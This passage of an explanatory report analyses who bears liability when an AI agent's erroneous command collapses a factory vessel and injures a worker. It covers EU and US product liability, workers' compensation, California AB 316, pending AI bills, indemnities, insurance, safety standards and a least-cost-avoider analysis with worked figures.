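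These high-risk duties would not yet apply to an accident in 2027. From 20 January that year, however, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design control systems so that errors in their logic do not lead to dangerous situations. A worker could use a breach of this rule to establish a presumption that the cleaning unit was defective. Until detailed official AI standards appear, manufacturers should assess risks against current technical standards and also take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability, according to another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026).

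### An injury at work in the United States

If the factory were in the United States, the worker would normally claim workers' compensation first. This insurance pays for injuries at work regardless of fault, and in return employees usually give up the right to sue their employer. The rules vary by state, and there are exceptions, such as for harm the employer intended. Colleagues are usually protected from being sued too, so the worker could not normally sue the operator or an engineer employed by the factory.

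Suppose the worker earns $1,200 a week and cannot work for 15 weeks. Benefits typically replace about two-thirds of wages, so the worker would get $12,000 of the $18,000 in lost pay, plus medical care, but nothing for pain and suffering. To recover the rest, the worker has to sue somebody other than the employer, usually the company that made or installed the equipment. The integrator may therefore end up in court even if most people would blame the owner for refusing to buy a relief valve.

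The factory must still comply with federal law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. If the industry recognised that a closed vessel can collapse under vacuum and a practical remedy existed, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could fine the factory, but the money would not go to the worker.

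American product liability law is mostly state law. The worker could argue that the integrator's design was defective, and in many states would have to show a reasonable alternative design. This would be easy here, because an interlock between the vent and the cold rinse is cheap and familiar. The worker could also argue that the integrator failed to warn the factory about combining those commands. The model developer would have a defence much like the European one, since the maker of a sound component is generally not liable for a defect in the finished product unless it took a substantial part in designing it.

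How these rules apply to AI is less certain. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful developers must be. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But the threat of liability is a weak incentive if companies cannot predict whether they will lose in court.

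### California and the defence that the AI acted alone

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The law does not accept a responsibility gap as an excuse, so the integrator could not avoid liability by saying that the agent decided by itself to start the rinse. But the law does not make any particular company liable, and it allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The integrator could still say that the factory refused to buy a valve, and the developer could say that it could not have foreseen this use.

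An injured employee can lose a lot of money if suppliers prove that the employer was also at fault. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering, even when part of the fault lies with an employer that the worker cannot sue. Suppose those damages are $80,000 and a jury attributes half of the fault to the factory, 40% to the integrator and 10% to the model developer. The integrator pays $32,000 and the developer $8,000. The worker does not receive the remaining $40,000 from anyone, and this loss grows with the share of fault that the suppliers can prove against the factory.

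### Bills that are not law

Members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. It would require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors are still preparing the bill's text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the publication Transformer, reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Whether this would help the factory worker depends on how the final text defines "unintended action" and "third party".

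*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Rep. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, has separate liability provisions for developers and deployers. According to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Leake & Andersson, a deployer might be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the developer's share. This would be a substantial new risk for a factory that uses a model from a foreign start-up.

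The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a model state bill that would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. The bill would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. Another of the institute's model state bills would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

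### How contracts and insurance move the loss

The company that a court orders to pay an injured worker may not finally bear the loss, because companies often agree beforehand on an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. Suppose the integrator pays the worker $200,000. If the factory had promised to indemnify it for accidents with the cleaning system, the factory would have to repay the money. Many states allow this even when the factory is an employer that the worker cannot sue, provided it agreed in writing before the accident.

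Contracts also limit claims between the companies. Suppose the accident costs the factory $300,000 in repairs and lost production, and its contract caps the model developer's liability at one year's fees, or $20,000. Even if the developer was entirely at fault, the factory would normally recover no more than $20,000. A large food company might be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small one would probably have to accept the standard terms.

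In the EU, a contract cannot reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person, but companies can divide the cost among themselves. The Product Liability Directive allows a small software company and the manufacturer of the finished product to agree that the manufacturer will not seek repayment for defects in the software. This protects small suppliers from being ruined by a single claim, but it gives them less reason to prevent defects. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's model bill would void contracts that shift large developers' liability to other businesses.

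Insurance pays much of the remaining cost if a policy covers the accident. Workers' compensation insurance covers the benefits the employer owes, general liability insurance usually covers injuries to others, and equipment insurance may cover the vessel. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An integrator whose policy includes such an exclusion might turn to its technology or cyber insurance, but those policies often exclude bodily injury, so the integrator could be uninsured for a broken arm caused by an AI agent.

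A small integrator that is held liable might go bankrupt, leaving an injured worker with a valid claim and nobody to pay it. Factories can reduce this risk by asking for proof of insurance that specifically covers physical harm from AI. Insurers may require precautions, such as a relief valve or a limit on the agent's permissions.

### What safety standards change

IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It covers equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. Companies that follow it must analyse hazards, decide how reliable each safety function must be, test that function and record who was responsible for each step. The standard ranks safety functions in four safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a function that rarely has to act may fail between one in a hundred and one in ten of the times it is needed,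 and each higher level is ten times stricter.

IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at all but the lowest safety integrity level. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, goes into more detail. It covers both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. But it offers guidance rather than requirements, so a company cannot show a certificate of compliance with it, as it can with IEC 61508.

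Standards can determine who loses a lawsuit over negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. If the integrator's hazard analysis identified the vacuum, recommended a valve and recorded the owner's refusal, it would help the integrator's case and hurt the owner's. If the integrator never did the analysis, it would have to explain why it skipped a step that is normal in the industry.

Compliance with a voluntary standard is less useful against a European claim that does not depend on fault. A manufacturer avoids liability if the defect was due to compliance with a legal requirement, but a voluntary standard is not one. It can also avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may remove this defence. The defence would almost certainly fail for a closed vessel crushed by condensing steam, because engineers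 have long known of this danger. It could matter more for a failure that arises only from how several agents interact.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists often judge a liability rule by the total cost of accidents and precautions. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the cheapest precaution, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive one.

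Suppose the vessel has a 2% chance of collapsing each year without precautions, and a collapse costs $500,000 in total. The expected loss is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000 a year. The table compares three precautions, using invented figures.

| Precaution | Yearly cost per factory | Expected loss avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner fits a relief valve, which prevents 95% of collapses | $800 | $9,500 | $8,700 |
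| Integrator adds an interlock, which prevents 90% | $600 | $9,000 | $8,400 |
| Developer trains and tests the model on such hazards, which prevents 50%, for 200 factories | $10,000 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Developer does the same for 10,000 factories | $200 | $5,000 | $4,800 |

The case for making the deployer liable rests on its local knowledge and control. The deployer can see which vessels lack a valve, decides where to use the agent and sets the speed of production. A general-purpose developer cannot inspect every vessel its model might affect. If the developer were liable for every accident, it might ban industrial use or charge careful factories more to cover accidents at careless ones.

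The case for making the developer liable is stronger when many customers face the same fault. The developer's training and tests cost $2 million a year however many factories use the model. That is a waste at $10,000 per factory if 200 factories use it, but with 10,000 factories the cost falls to $200 each. A developer can also collect reports from all its customers and correct a dangerous fault after the first accident, whereas each owner might see such an accident only once. The Future of Life Institute uses a similar argument to support its proposal, that the law should hold responsible those who can test and safeguard the model.

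The factory owner and the developer may both need an incentive to take precautions. Once the owner has fitted a valve, the remaining expected loss is $500 a year. An interlock would prevent 90% of that, or $450, but it costs $600, so it is not worthwhile. Better training of the model by the developer would prevent half, or $250, and costs $200 per factory if 10,000 factories share the cost, so it is still worthwhile. With these figures, the best combination is the valve and better training. A rule that puts the whole loss on one party could discourage the other from taking its precaution, unless they can agree by contract on who does what.

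One reason not to ban indemnities altogether is that they let companies assign a risk to whichever of them can reduce it more cheaply. If the integrator can add an interlock for less than the developer would spend retraining the model, a contract can give the integrator both the job and the risk. This argument assumes that the companies understand the risk and can bargain over it. It is weak for a small factory that has to accept standard terms, and the worker has no say in the contract.

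Liability also matters less when an accident damages the owner's own property. Suppose $300,000 of the $500,000 is damage to the vessel and lost production. The valve would save the owner $5,700 a year even if the owner never paid anything for injuries, so an $800 valve is still worth buying. But suppose an accident with a robot arm causes the same $200,000 in injury and only $20,000 in damage to the factory, with the same probabilities. An $800 guard that prevented 95% of such accidents would save the owner just $380 a year. The owner would have a financial reason to buy it only if insurance premiums, fines, indemnities or a lawsuit made the owner bear enough of the injury's cost.
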